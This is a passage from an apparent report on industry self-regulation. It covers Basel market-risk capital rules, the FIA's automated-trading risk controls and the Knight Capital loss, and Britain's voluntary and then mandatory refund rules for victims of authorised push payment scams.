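The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision (now spelled Basel) brings together bank supervisors from major economies. In 1993 it proposed a standard method for calculating how much capital banks should hold against falls in market prices. Banks asked to use their own models instead, and the committee agreed. According to the Basle Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996), a bank using its own model had to hold capital equal to the higher of two amounts:

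- the previous day's value at risk, using a 99% confidence level and a ten-day period
- at least three times the average of that daily figure over the preceding 60 business days

In symbols, capital = max(V₁, k × (V₁ + V₂ + … + V₆₀) / 60), where Vᵢ is the ten-day figure from i business days ago and k is at least 3. A bank whose losses exceeded its one-day estimates too often had to use a higher k, up to 4.

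Banks could multiply a one-day figure by the square root of ten, about 3.16, to get a ten-day figure. If daily price changes are independent and equally variable, their variances add up, so ten days have ten times the variance of one day and √10 times the standard deviation. A one-day figure of $10 million becomes about $31.6 million over ten days. If the ten-day figure has been steady for 60 days, the bank needs three times that amount, or about $95 million.

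| Situation ($ million) | Yesterday's ten-day figure | 60-day average | Multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-day figure steady at 10 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 3 | 94.9 |
| One-day figure doubled to 20 yesterday | 63.2 | 32.1 | 3 | 96.4 |
| Steady at 10, with the maximum penalty | 31.6 | 31.6 | 4 | 126.5 |

A sudden doubling of measured risk barely moves the requirement at first, because the previous day is only one of the 60 days averaged. The previous day's figure sets the requirement only when it is more than three times the average.

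Banks complained that the multiplier was too high, and some said their models were precise enough to need none. The Basle Committee kept it, replying that markets have more extreme days than the usual statistical assumptions allow and that models "cannot adequately capture event risk arising from exceptional market circumstances." The six securities firms had rejected a multiplier in their own framework, which was never meant to impose capital requirements. A bank with the portfolio in the example had to hold $95 million, while a securities firm's affiliate with the same portfolio reported an estimate and decided for itself how much capital to hold.

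The banks still benefited from the arrangement. The Basle Committee (1996) reported that tests on actual portfolios showed the banks' models would "generally produce a lower capital charge than the standardised approach". It considered this a fair reward for diversifying and building better models. American regulators issued a matching rule in September 1996 (OCC, 1996).

The committee was initially more cautious about specific risk, the risk that a company's bond or share falls in price for reasons specific to that company. It found that banks' models generally missed defaults and similar events, so it required capital for specific risk of at least half the standard charge. It removed that minimum in September 1997 after further work with the industry. The Basle Committee's *Modifications to the Market Risk Amendment* let banks use their models for specific risk but required them to multiply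 the models' figure for that risk by four until they could show that the models captured default and event risk. Banks lost heavily on this kind of risk ten years later.

### Losses beyond the measure

A bank with an accurate 99% value-at-risk measure should see losses exceed it on two or three trading days a year. UBS reported 29 such days in 2007 and 50 in 2008, while Deutsche Bank reported 12 and 35. Regulators penalized a poor model by raising the bank's capital multiplier, but the multiplier reached its maximum at ten such days, so 50 days raised UBS's multiplier no more than ten would have.

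The models relied on data from several unusually calm years and treated the safest-rated slices of mortgage securities as if they could hardly lose value. UBS lost about $18.7 billion on American home loans in 2007. Value at risk is particularly bad at detecting this sort of position. Suppose a bank sells insurance on a bond and has a 0.5% chance of having to pay $500 million within ten days. Leaving aside the fee the bank earns, the position's 99% value at risk is zero, because the chance of a loss is below 1%. A trader can therefore take on a potentially ruinous risk without using any of the desk's limit.

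In July 2009, the Basel Committee added a second charge based on value at risk in a period of severe market stress, and another for defaults and downgrades in the trading book. It estimated that these and related changes would more than triple the average large bank's capital for market risk. The increase gives a rough idea of how far the old requirement fell short of what the committee wanted after seeing a crisis.

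In 2016 the committee decided to replace value at risk in the main capital calculation with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. In the bond example, a fifth of those cases produce a loss of $500 million and the rest produce none, so the expected shortfall is $100 million, while the value at risk is zero. By 2016 banks had used value at risk in their capital calculations for nearly two decades, and their systems and examiners' checks had come to depend on it, a mild case of lock-in.

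### The override and the dealers' defence

Title VII of the Dodd-Frank Act, enacted in July 2010, undid much of the 2000 act. It divided oversight of swaps between the CFTC and the SEC, and required dealers to register, hold capital, and collect collateral. Firms must report their trades and send many standard swaps through a clearing house, which stands between buyer and seller and collects collateral from both, so that one side's failure doesn't fall directly on the other. In 1999 regulators had wanted to make clearing easier but had not proposed requiring it.

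The dealers' voluntary efforts had real benefits. Their recommendations spread netting, daily valuation and independent risk control, and an official at the Comptroller's office told American Banker in 1998 that the Group of Thirty's report was still "a very solid template". The capital rule was an advance too, since the 1988 international accord had no explicit charge for market risk. When Lehman failed in September 2008, a London clearing house that dealers had voluntarily supported closed out Lehman's $9 trillion portfolio of interest rate swaps without loss to other members.

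The worst derivatives losses also arose outside the six firms' framework. AIG, an insurance group, had sold protection on mortgage securities through a derivatives affiliate, and in September 2008 it needed an $85 billion loan from the Federal Reserve. GAO, Congress's auditor, had wanted this type of dealer regulated in 1994, and in 1996 it still found a regulatory gap for insurers' affiliates. A federal savings bank regulator later supervised AIG's parent company but failed to grasp the danger.

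The AIG case is weaker support for the voluntary approach as a whole. AIG's customers were large banks and securities firms, whose caution was supposed to make regulation unnecessary. Many at first accepted AIG's top credit rating in place of collateral, and protected themselves only when that rating was already in danger.

The securities firms' own record is also poor. In 2004 the SEC let the five largest investment banks use their own models to calculate capital at their main brokerage businesses, in return for accepting voluntary SEC supervision of the whole group. Their trade association had asked for something similar ten years earlier. By the end of September 2008 Lehman was bankrupt, Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch had agreed to sell themselves to banks, and the SEC's chairman had closed the programme, saying voluntary regulation did not work. Property losses and dependence on short-term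 borrowing caused most of the harm at these firms, so the derivatives standards were only a small part of the cause.

### The four answers

Dealers and their allies wrote the standards, with help from the SEC on the six firms' 1995 framework. That framework never became binding, but the Group of Thirty's advice gained force through bank supervision, and value at risk did so through capital rules. Regulators added a multiplier to value at risk, supplemented it after 2008 and then began to replace it. They still kept part of the dealers' approach. Rules on collateral for swaps outside clearing houses use a 99% confidence level and a ten-day period, and dealers commonly meet them with a model that their trade association maintains.

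The standards almost certainly improved controls at firms that followed them. In 1994, the auditors had set out what federal rules could have required of securities and insurance affiliates instead: federal examinations, capital requirements and better information. Such rules would have given a federal examiner a reason to look inside AIG's derivatives business, though they would not have prevented the crisis, since banks already had examiners and capital requirements and still lost enormous sums. The six firms' promises about their own conduct probably made a law seem less urgent and so helped to leave AIG's derivatives business unexamined, although AIG had made no such promises.

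## Trading firms' risk controls for automated trading

By 2010, computer programs could send more than 1,000 orders a second to American stock exchanges. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty program that sends repeated orders for 300 shares at $20 each. If nobody noticed for two minutes, it would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Derivatives dealers in the 1990s could value their portfolios once a day, but a daily check is far too late for automated trading, so the safeguards also have to be software.

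Some of the fastest traders were avoiding even the existing safeguards. Only registered brokers can be members of an American stock exchange, so other firms trade under a broker's identity, and the broker is legally responsible for what they do. Under "naked access", a customer's orders reached the exchange without any prior check. The SEC cited an estimate that such orders made up 38% of American share trading. Checks delay orders, if only by a fraction of a millisecond, so a broker that insisted on them could lose customers to one that didn't.

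### The industry's recommendations

The Futures Industry Association (FIA), a trade body for futures brokers and exchanges, set up a working group on direct access in January 2010. The group's 14 members were exchanges, trading firms and clearing firms, which guarantee their customers' trades. It published FIA's *Market Access Risk Management Recommendations* (2010) in April.

This time the industry did not start before the SEC, which had proposed a rule for stockbrokers that same January. FIA sent the SEC its report (FIA, 2010) on 6 May. That afternoon American share prices fell more than 5% within minutes and then recovered, in what is now known as the flash crash. In November a second FIA group, made up of firms that trade their own money, published *Recommendations for Risk Controls for Trading Firms* (FIA, 2010).

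The wording became stricter over those months. In April the FIA wrote that trading systems "can have" a manual kill button, and in November that they "should have" one. Slides from CFTC (2011) show that by March 2011 a subcommittee advising the CFTC had reduced the two reports to a short list of controls that trading firms "must establish", though the list was still only advice. Staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago also used industry recommendations as a baseline for questioning brokers, according to the bank's *How Do Broker-Dealers/Futures Commission Merchants Control the Risks of High Speed*.

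The FIA sensibly wanted exchanges to run the basic checks themselves, so that every order would be delayed equally and careful brokers wouldn't lose business. Clearing firms would set the limits for their own customers. The FIA admitted that having clearing firms set limits on the customer's own system instead had a serious flaw, because the customer could override them.

### How the controls work

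Each control catches errors that others miss. Suppose a trading firm normally buys 50 contracts at a time, at about $100 each.

- **Order size limit.** A maximum of 500 contracts per order blocks an order for 5,000 that a trader typed by mistake.
- **Price collar.** A collar of 5% blocks a bid of $1,000 when the market price is $100.
- **Message throttle.** A program that sends a thousand ordinary-looking orders for 50 contracts passes both of those checks. A cap on messages per second slows it down.
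- **Position and credit limits.** A position limit caps how much a firm can accumulate, however slowly. If the limit is 500 contracts, and the firm holds 300 and has unfilled orders for 150, the system refuses an order for another 100. A credit limit does the same for the money a broker could lose if its customer cannot pay.
- **Execution throttle.** The system counts how often a strategy has traded and re-entered the market on its own. After a set number of times it shuts down until a person restarts it.
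- **Kill switch.** One command cancels all open orders and blocks new ones. The FIA wanted clearing firms to have this power at the exchange, as well as trading firms in their own systems.
- **Testing before release.** Conformance tests check that a firm's software can place and cancel orders and understand the exchange's replies. They do not show that the trading strategy is sound, so the FIA also wanted trading, risk and software managers to approve each new system and verify the firm's internal tests.

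The FIA let each firm set its own numerical limits. That is reasonable, since a normal order in one market would be very large in another, but it also means a firm could claim to have an order size limit even if that limit were five million contracts.

### What regulators kept and changed

The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. It requires brokers to automatically block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes before they reach the market. The rule ended naked access, in which customers traded through a broker without these checks. Because it applied to every broker, those that checked orders no longer lost business to those that didn't.

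Several commenters, including some brokers, wanted exchanges to take responsibility for some of the checks. The SEC let brokers use exchanges' tools but kept the brokers responsible, and required the controls to be under their "direct and exclusive control". It argued that a customer that controlled its own limits would in effect be policing itself. Smaller firms objected that the extra delay would make their trading strategies useless. The SEC accepted that the rule might lead some small brokers to merge, but judged it worthwhile.

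Brokers also have to count orders against a customer's credit limit when the orders enter the market, not when they trade, though they may discount orders that are unlikely to be filled. A broker that gives a customer $1 million of credit across five exchanges can set a limit of $200,000 at each, but it cannot move unused credit from one exchange to another.

In Europe, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, issued guidelines first. FOA, a London trade body, then told its members to take their "initial lead" from those guidelines in its *Guidance on Systems and Controls for Electronic Trading Environments* (2012). Binding rules followed under MiFID II, the European Union's main law on securities markets. ESMA drafted the technical standard that the European Commission adopted as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017).

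Parts of that regulation closely resemble the FIA's November 2010 report. Both call for "repeated automated execution" throttles and for risk limits based on a firm's capital, clearing arrangements, experience and risk tolerance. Both also call for firms to reconcile electronic trading logs "as soon as practicable". The Commission changed "should" to "shall" and added a good deal of other material.

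| Control | FIA (2010) | SEC rule (2010) | EU regulation (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order size | Maximum quantity per order | Kept | Tightened: maximum value as well as quantity |
| Price collar | Blocks orders outside a set range | Kept | Tightened: also applies over a period of time |
| Message throttle | Cap on messages in a short period | Not named, but brokers must catch duplicate orders | Kept |
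| Credit and position limits | Set by the trading firm and its clearing firm | Tightened: automatic limits for each customer and for the broker as a whole | Tightened: firms must also be able to calculate exposure in real time |
| Execution throttle | Shuts down until a person restarts it | Left out | Kept, in similar words |
| Kill switch | For trading and clearing firms | Not named | Tightened: firms must know which algorithm and trader sent each order |
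| Testing | Conformance tests and internal approval | Not named, but the chief executive must certify the controls each year | Tightened: separate test environment and yearly stress tests at twice the recent peak |

Neither rule includes the FIA's advice that trading systems monitor a regular "heartbeat" signal from the exchange and cancel their orders if it stops. The European rule adds a requirement that monitoring systems raise alerts within five seconds of a problem. Neither regulator prescribed the size of the limits.

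### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker, handled about 10% of trading in American listed shares. On 1 August 2012, more than a year after brokers first had to comply with the SEC's rule, a software error cost it over $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the incident.

The New York Stock Exchange was starting a new programme for small investors' orders that morning, and Knight had added code for it to its router, a system that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The router's servers still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and had not retested the function. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

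In late July a technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody did. When the market opened, customers' orders reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. Power Peg had no working counter, so it kept trading after the orders were complete.

Over 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced about four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it owed $3.15 billion of other shares it had sold without owning. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but these were not designed as alerts and staff did not generally read them. Engineers later removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

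An order size limit would not have helped Knight, because the average trade was only about 100 shares. Knight's existing price limit did not cover these orders, which had arrived before the market opened. A message throttle might have slowed the losses, but the cap would have had to be high because the router handled at least 1% of the country's share trading.

The execution throttle was a much better fit. Each customer order led to nearly 19,000 trades on average, and a throttle that shut the system down after even a few hundred would have prevented almost all of them. The FIA had described this control more than two years earlier, but for trading strategies rather than routers, and the SEC had left it out of its rule.

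Following the SEC's requirement for capital limits would have worked too. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so they would have reached the limit almost immediately. Even a firm-wide limit of $100 million would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds. If losses rose in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost about $7 million by then.

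A kill switch would have helped Knight Capital only if someone had been ready to use it. The firm had no procedures for halting its router when it malfunctioned, and no supervisory guidance for employees on handling a serious incident. A second technician comparing the eight servers might have prevented the episode.

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, according to SEC (2013), in the agency's first case under the market access rule. That was less than 3% of what the error had already cost. The SEC's reading of the rule probably mattered more than the penalty. The rule does not mention software releases, but the agency found that controls "reasonably designed" to manage risk had to include procedures for deploying code. A broad requirement like this, similar to the control objectives in the American banks' AI framework, can cover failures it does not list, but firms may learn what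 it means only after someone has broken it.

### The futures regulator's retreat

Futures trading had no equivalent of the SEC's case. The CFTC already required clearing firms to screen customers' orders against risk limits, but many firms trading their own money were not registered with it. After the flash crash and Knight, the agency asked the industry more than 120 questions about automated trading, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *CFTC Withdraws Regulation AT and Proposes New Electronic Trading Risk Principles*.

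In December 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Reg AT. The rule would have required controls at several stages of each transaction, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal*. It would also have required proprietary algorithmic traders to register with the CFTC, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *Farewell Reg AT, Hello Electronic Trading Principles* (2020).

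The most contentious part of the plan would have let the CFTC inspect source code, the instructions that make up a trading program, without a subpoena. Firms regarded their code as their most valuable secret and feared that a government agency might leak it or lose it to hackers. A subpoena would also give them a chance to object before handing over the code. In 2016 the CFTC revised the plan to require its commissioners' approval for a request, but that did not satisfy the opponents.

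Trading firms had a reasonable case against detailed rules. Trading technology changes faster than federal regulations, and exchanges know their own markets better than an agency does. Many firms already had the controls the CFTC wanted to require.

But even if good firms already had these controls, others may not have. Registration would have let the CFTC identify the firms running the algorithms and examine them directly. Exchanges also earn fees from the traders they are supposed to restrain. When an algorithm malfunctions, investigators may need to see the exact code that was running. The CFTC might have had more success if it had dropped the source code provision and kept the rest.

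In June 2020, CFTC commissioners voted 3–2 to withdraw the proposal. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) rejected the prescriptive controls, compulsory registration and access to source code. The commissioners voted 4–1 to propose three principles for exchanges instead, and they adopted final rules that December, as Rosen (2020) reported in *CFTC approves electronic trading and bankruptcy rulemakings in year’s final open meeting*.

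Under the principles, exchanges must have rules to prevent and reduce disruptions from electronic trading, apply controls to electronic orders before they trade, and promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Cancels and Replaces Proposed Regulation AT* (2020) notes that the proposal required no specific set of controls and did not make exchanges automatically liable when something went wrong. An exchange with adequate controls already in place might therefore have had little to change.

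FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020) described the principles as based on "extensive discussions" with its members and others. FIA had asked ten years earlier for exchanges to run the basic checks, and the CFTC had now settled on much the same arrangement.

### Warnings that traders can dismiss

Required controls do not always stop a bad order. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's systems blocked $255 billion of it and passed the rest to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. A pop-up window had shown hundreds of warnings, but the trader could dismiss them all without scrolling through the list. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024.

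Britain kept the European regulation after leaving the EU. In August 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority published a review of trading firms' compliance with it. The review found improvements since 2018 but continuing weaknesses at some firms, including in the technical knowledge of compliance staff, which matters more as algorithms become harder to understand.

Most of these controls work equally well on trading systems that use AI, because they check the orders, not the reasoning behind them. A price collar blocks a bid of $1,000 whether it came from a typing error or a neural network. Testing is harder, since a model that learns from new data may behave differently from the version the firm approved.

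Controls at individual firms are also poorly suited to detecting when many AI systems sell at once, each within its own limits. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that models might also learn that periods of market stress are profitable and act to make them more likely. An order limit could restrict the damage from such a model but would not reveal what it was doing.

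### The four answers

Exchanges, clearing firms and trading firms wrote the FIA's recommendations. European regulators made much of the content binding and kept some of the wording. The SEC developed its rule in parallel and made brokers responsible for the controls. The CFTC eventually left the details of its 2020 principles to exchanges.

The recommendations probably improved protection in Europe, where regulators could start from a list of controls that practitioners already considered workable. Their effect on American futures markets is less clear. The CFTC's proposed Regulation AT would have required much more of trading firms than the final principles do. The industry's existing controls gave opponents a good argument against the proposal, but the dispute over source code and the agency's change of leadership after the 2016 election probably did more to defeat it.

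Nobody has shown that the stricter regimes have fewer accidents. Many of the same firms trade American shares, American futures and European markets, so a researcher could compare how often exchanges in each have to cancel mistaken trades. Some exchanges publish those records. Exchanges differ in when they cancel a trade, so the comparison would need care, but it would be better evidence than counting the controls in each rule, because firms don't always follow the rules. Knight, for example, did not follow a binding rule that would have prevented most of its loss.

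## Britain's voluntary refund code for scam victims

Card networks, derivatives dealers and trading firms wrote their standards without giving consumer groups a vote. When Britain began drafting a code on refunds for scam victims in 2018, a regulator gave consumer groups as many seats on the drafting committee as banks. The code took effect in 2019, and a law replaced it in 2024. Officials counted refunds under both, so this case has better before-and-after figures than the earlier ones, although the two sets aren't fully comparable.

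The code covered authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. A home buyer, for example, might send a deposit to a criminal's account, believing it belongs to their solicitor. If a thief had stolen the buyer's password and made the transfer, the bank would normally have had to refund it. But because the buyer had authorised the payment, the bank was not liable for the loss if it had correctly processed the account details the buyer entered, as the Payment Systems Regulator's *Authorised push payment (APP) scams* (2021) explains.

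The law firm Foot Anstey's *The CRM code on app fraud* reports that victims lost £354.3 million to this kind of fraud in 2018. Banks returned about £83 million of it, or 23%, according to their trade body, UK Finance.

### A complaint and a committee

In September 2016 the consumer body Which? filed a super-complaint, which required the Payment Systems Regulator to respond within 90 days. Which? proposed making banks refund scam victims unless the customer had acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The regulator declined because it had too little evidence to justify the change and worried about unintended consequences (Payment Systems Regulator, *Which? authorised push payments super-complaint*, 2016). It asked the industry to collect proper statistics and agree on how to respond to scams. It also noticed that the bank receiving the money had less reason to prevent fraud than the bank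 sending it, since the victim was the sending bank's customer.

By November 2017 the Payment Systems Regulator favoured refunds for victims who had taken enough care. UK Finance and five payment firms warned that this could make customers careless, encourage fraudsters and slow down payments. The regulator's *Authorised push payment scams* (2018) answered that a well-designed scheme would give both banks and customers a reason to prevent fraud. But the regulator chose a voluntary industry code rather than a rule.

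The committee's consumer members came from Which?, the charities Age UK and Toynbee Hall, and the Financial Conduct Authority's consumer panel, according to the APP Scams Steering Group's *Summary of first meeting 5 April 2018* (2019). Its industry members came from Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, Metro Bank and a trade association for electronic money firms. UK Finance ran the secretariat, and the Treasury, the police and regulators sent observers. The independent chair answered to the Payment Systems Regulator. This committee would have come much closer than the card networks' council to passing the American test of balance.

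Which?'s *Authorised Push Payment Scams Steering Group consultation* (2018) broadly supported the draft code as a step towards fairer treatment. The Contingent Reimbursement Model Code took effect on 28 May 2019 with eight signatories, which owned 17 bank brands. Together they handled more than 85% of authorised push payments, according to the Lending Standards Board's *LSB establishes Advisory Group*. The board, a self-regulatory body, took over supervision of the code that July.

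### Refunds with exceptions

Banks that signed the code promised to refund victims by default, but they could refuse if the customer had:

- ignored an effective warning
- paid without a reasonable basis for believing that the payment was genuine
- been grossly negligent
- failed, as a small business or charity, to follow its own payment procedures

Customers whom the bank judged vulnerable to the scam were supposed to get their money back even if one of these exceptions applied.

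Banks wanted a clearer definition of how careful customers had to be, while consumer groups wanted to drop the requirement, according to the law firm BCLP's *Authorised Push Payment Scams* (2019). The committee couldn't find a compromise, so it kept the vague wording and promised a guide for banks.

The code also divided the cost according to fault. If a customer lost £9,000 and only the two banks had broken the code's standards, each paid £4,500. If the customer was also at fault, each bank paid £3,000 and the customer lost the remaining £3,000. When nobody was at fault, the refund came from a fund that several large banks had set up.

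Customers could appeal to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order a bank to pay compensation. BCLP noted that the committee expected the ombudsman to consider the code in its decisions, so a bank that signed could not interpret the exceptions entirely as it liked.

### The same code at different banks

By early 2021, victims were still getting back less than half of the losses that banks assessed under the code, even counting money recovered from criminals' accounts. Some banks told the Payment Systems Regulator that the exceptions were hard to apply. The regulator saw the same problem in a December 2020 review of banks' scam warnings by the Lending Standards Board. Each bank first decided for itself whether its warning had been effective, and it could avoid paying a refund if it decided that the warning had been.

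The Lending Standards Board's *Seeing the whole picture* (2020) also reminded banks to consider the individual customer and the sophistication of the scam before using the "reasonable basis" exception.

Refunds did increase. The 14 largest banking groups refunded 61% of losses in 2022 and 67% in 2023, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Authorised push payment (APP) scams performance report* (2024), which named each bank. These are some of its figures:

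| Bank | Code member in 2023 | Losses refunded, 2022 | Losses refunded, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationwide | Yes | 78% | 87% |
| HSBC and First Direct | Yes | 73% | 76% |
| Barclays | Yes | 70% | 72% |
| Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland | Yes | 49% | 55% |
| Starling | Yes | 37% | 48% |
| Metro Bank | Yes | 42% | 46% |
| TSB | No | 91% | 88% |
| Monzo | No | 22% | 17% |
| Danske Bank | No | 20% | 13% |
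| AIB | No | 10% | 9% |

Banks that signed the code refunded 68% of scam losses in 2023. Non-members refunded 17%, excluding TSB, which had its own refund guarantee. This gap probably exaggerates the code's effect, because banks already willing to pay refunds had more reason to join. The code couldn't raise the minimum at banks that stayed out, and refund rates at two members, Nationwide and Metro Bank, still differed by 41 percentage points. Metro Bank and the Co-operative Bank left the code in March 2024.

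The figures offer little support for the banks' warning about careless customers. In 2023, TSB and Metro Bank customers lost the same amount to scams, £266 for every £1 million they sent, although TSB refunded nearly twice as large a share of losses. A comparison of two banks with different customers isn't conclusive, but if generous refunds led to much more fraud, it would probably show up at TSB.

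The code was weakest in how it dealt with the banks and payment firms that received scam payments. It could assign costs to the receiving bank, but the Payment Systems Regulator described liability under the voluntary system as resting solely with the sending bank. Payment firms outside the 14 largest groups received 38% of the money lost to scams in 2023 but only 17% of consumer payments by value. A late revision required members to monitor incoming payments by December 2023, according to FF News' *Code Regulator Ramps Up Requirements to Stop Scams*, but it did not apply to receiving firms that had never joined.

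### Parliament takes over

Until Parliament changed the law in 2023, the Payment Systems Regulator could not force banks to refund victims. The rule that protected a bank after it correctly processed a payment came from European Union law and prevented British public bodies from requiring refunds. The rule stayed in British law after the country left the EU, but Parliament could now remove it. Payment firms did not need to wait for Parliament, however. The regulator pointed out in 2021 that they could write compulsory refunds into the rules of Faster Payments, the network that carries most of these transfers.

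The industry did not do so. Section 72 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 then required the regulator to make refunds compulsory, according to *FPS Reimbursement Rules Schedule 4* (2024). The regulator ordered Pay.UK, which operates Faster Payments, to add the requirement to its rulebook and told all payment firms to comply, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement consolidated policy statement* (2025). The Bank of England introduced similar rules for CHAPS, its network for large payments. The compulsory scheme replaced the voluntary code on 7 October 2024.

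| | Voluntary code | Mandatory scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | Those that signed | All that offer customers accounts using Faster Payments or CHAPS |
| Who pays | Depends on fault | Sending and receiving firms pay half each |
| Usual deadline | Decision in 15 business days | Refund in five business days |
| Maximum refund | None | £85,000 per claim |
| Excess the customer pays | None | Up to £100, if the bank chooses |
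| Lack of care by the customer | Several grounds for refusal | Refusal only for gross negligence |

The regulator had planned a maximum refund of £415,000, matching the ombudsman's limit at the time. In September 2024, weeks before the launch, it cut this to £85,000, the limit on protected bank deposits, after payment firms argued that a few huge claims could endanger smaller companies. More than 99% of eligible claims in the first year fell below the new maximum. But someone who loses a £200,000 house deposit is now guaranteed only £85,000, whereas a firm that had signed the voluntary code would have owed the full amount unless an exception applied.

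Under the new rules, customers must pay attention to warnings, report a scam promptly, answer the bank's questions and agree to involve the police if asked. A bank can refuse a refund only if it shows that the customer failed to do one of these things through gross negligence, which the Financial Conduct Authority describes as "a very significant degree of carelessness". The bank can't use this exception or charge the excess if a customer's vulnerability made the scam materially harder to resist. The scheme excludes international transfers, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and ordinary disputes with sellers.

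### How much more victims got back

Over the first 18 months, banks refunded 88% of the money lost in eligible claims, or £316 million, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). They rejected only 3% of claims on the grounds that the customer had been too careless. The 88% is not comparable with the 67% for 2023, because it leaves out claims that banks judge to be outside the scheme. Suppose customers report losses of £100, including £25 sent to cryptocurrency exchanges and therefore outside the scheme, and banks refund £66 of the other £75. The banks have refunded 88% of eligible losses but only 66% of all losses.

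Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, makes a fairer comparison by measuring refunds as a share of all confirmed domestic scam losses. That share rose from 54% before the scheme to 65% afterwards. UK Finance's figures for personal accounts show a smaller increase, from 61% in 2024 to 64% in 2025, though some of the 2025 claims concerned scams from before the new rules. The regulator's announcement, *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, reported the rise from 54% to 65% and a 97% refund rate for eligible claims. The dashboard's 88% is lower than the 97% partly because it counts losses above the maximum and within the excess as unrefunded.

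Refunds still vary between banks under the mandatory scheme. Frontier Economics found that firms refunded between 21% and 94% of losses, although some of the difference came from how they recorded claims. One firm rejected more than a quarter of its claims because customers had been careless, while others never used that exception. Former members of the voluntary code each refunded at least 48% of losses, and no other firm in the sample refunded more than 45%. Frontier Economics counted TSB as a member because of the bank's guarantee. The code may have created lasting habits at these banks, or the banks that joined may have been more generous from the start.

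### Less fraud, or fraud somewhere else

The value of scam payments made through Faster Payments was about 21% lower in the scheme's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year, according to Frontier Economics. The firm counted scams by payment date rather than claim date, and adjusted for a peak each summer. To compare the periods fairly, it included only scams that victims reported within six months. This excludes many investment scams, which victims can take more than a year to recognise.

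The rules applied to every firm at once, so the evaluators had no unaffected group for comparison and instead looked at which firms improved most. Among the five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their payments, that rate fell by 52% to 94%. Among the five that had received the least, it fell by at most 23%, and at some it did not fall. This isn't conclusive, because firms with unusually bad figures tend to improve anyway. But receiving firms had just become liable for half of each refund, and one company outside the old code called the requirement "the main driver behind the investment" it made in fraud controls.

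Fraud had also started falling before the scheme began. Losses at the 14 largest banking groups fell by 12% in 2023, and in the first half of 2024 they were 18% lower than a year earlier, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *2024 APP scam performance data* (2026). Some firms were probably preparing for the new rules, which the regulator had finalised in December 2023. Frontier Economics considers its estimate of the benefits conservative because, it argues, fraud would otherwise have grown, but the earlier decline makes that growth less certain.

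Some criminals may have moved to payments outside the scheme. Losses from international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, and losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, though the growth of cryptocurrency explains part of that second increase. The scheme cost payment firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, not counting refunds. Subtracting this from the £73 million fall in fraud leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If the scheme caused all of the increase in international scams, and scams not yet reported fell as much as the others, the result is between a net loss of £4 million and a net gain of £8 million.

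Banks now interrupt or delay more payments, mainly those they consider risky. Since October 2024 a separate law has let them hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than before. Frontier Economics found no clear evidence that people were using Faster Payments less, but had little data on how much the delays inconvenienced legitimate customers.

### Did the code delay the law?

Refunds became compulsory eight years after Which? complained, and for the last five of those years the banks could point to a working code. Customers of firms that had not joined it often got little or nothing back. One reading is that the code gave the regulator a reason to wait, much as the derivatives dealers' promises had in Washington.

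The dates mostly suggest otherwise. The rule inherited from European law barred the regulator from requiring refunds until 2023, and Parliament could not remove it before the end of 2020. The regulator publicly proposed compulsory refunds in February 2021, less than two years after the code took effect. The earlier delay was partly due to the regulator's own doubts in 2016, and much of the later delay was due to the time needed to pass and implement a law.

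The code also gave the regulator evidence it had lacked in 2016. It showed that large banks could afford to refund many victims, that vague exceptions led to inconsistent decisions, and that receiving firms needed a stronger reason to act. The mandatory scheme kept the code's basic promise but changed the exceptions and the incentives for receiving firms. This strengthens the case for calling the code a trial, though a slow one that the industry could have ended sooner by changing the payment network's rules itself.

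### The four answers

Banks and consumer groups wrote the code at the request of the Payment Systems Regulator. Banks chose whether to sign it, but the ombudsman and the threat of legislation gave it some force. In its new scheme, the regulator kept the principle of refunding victims, made it universal, narrowed the exceptions and split the cost equally. It also added a maximum refund and an excess, which made the scheme less generous to some victims. The regulator planned to begin a formal consultation on further changes in December 2026, according to its *APP scams policy roadmap*.

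The code probably raised average refunds between 2019 and 2024 well above what victims would otherwise have received, since without it there would probably have been no rule for the first part of that period. It did little for customers of the least generous firms. The law has brought many of those customers higher refunds and has probably reduced domestic fraud, but its net benefit depends heavily on how much of that fraud has moved elsewhere.

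## Self-regulation of American stockbrokers

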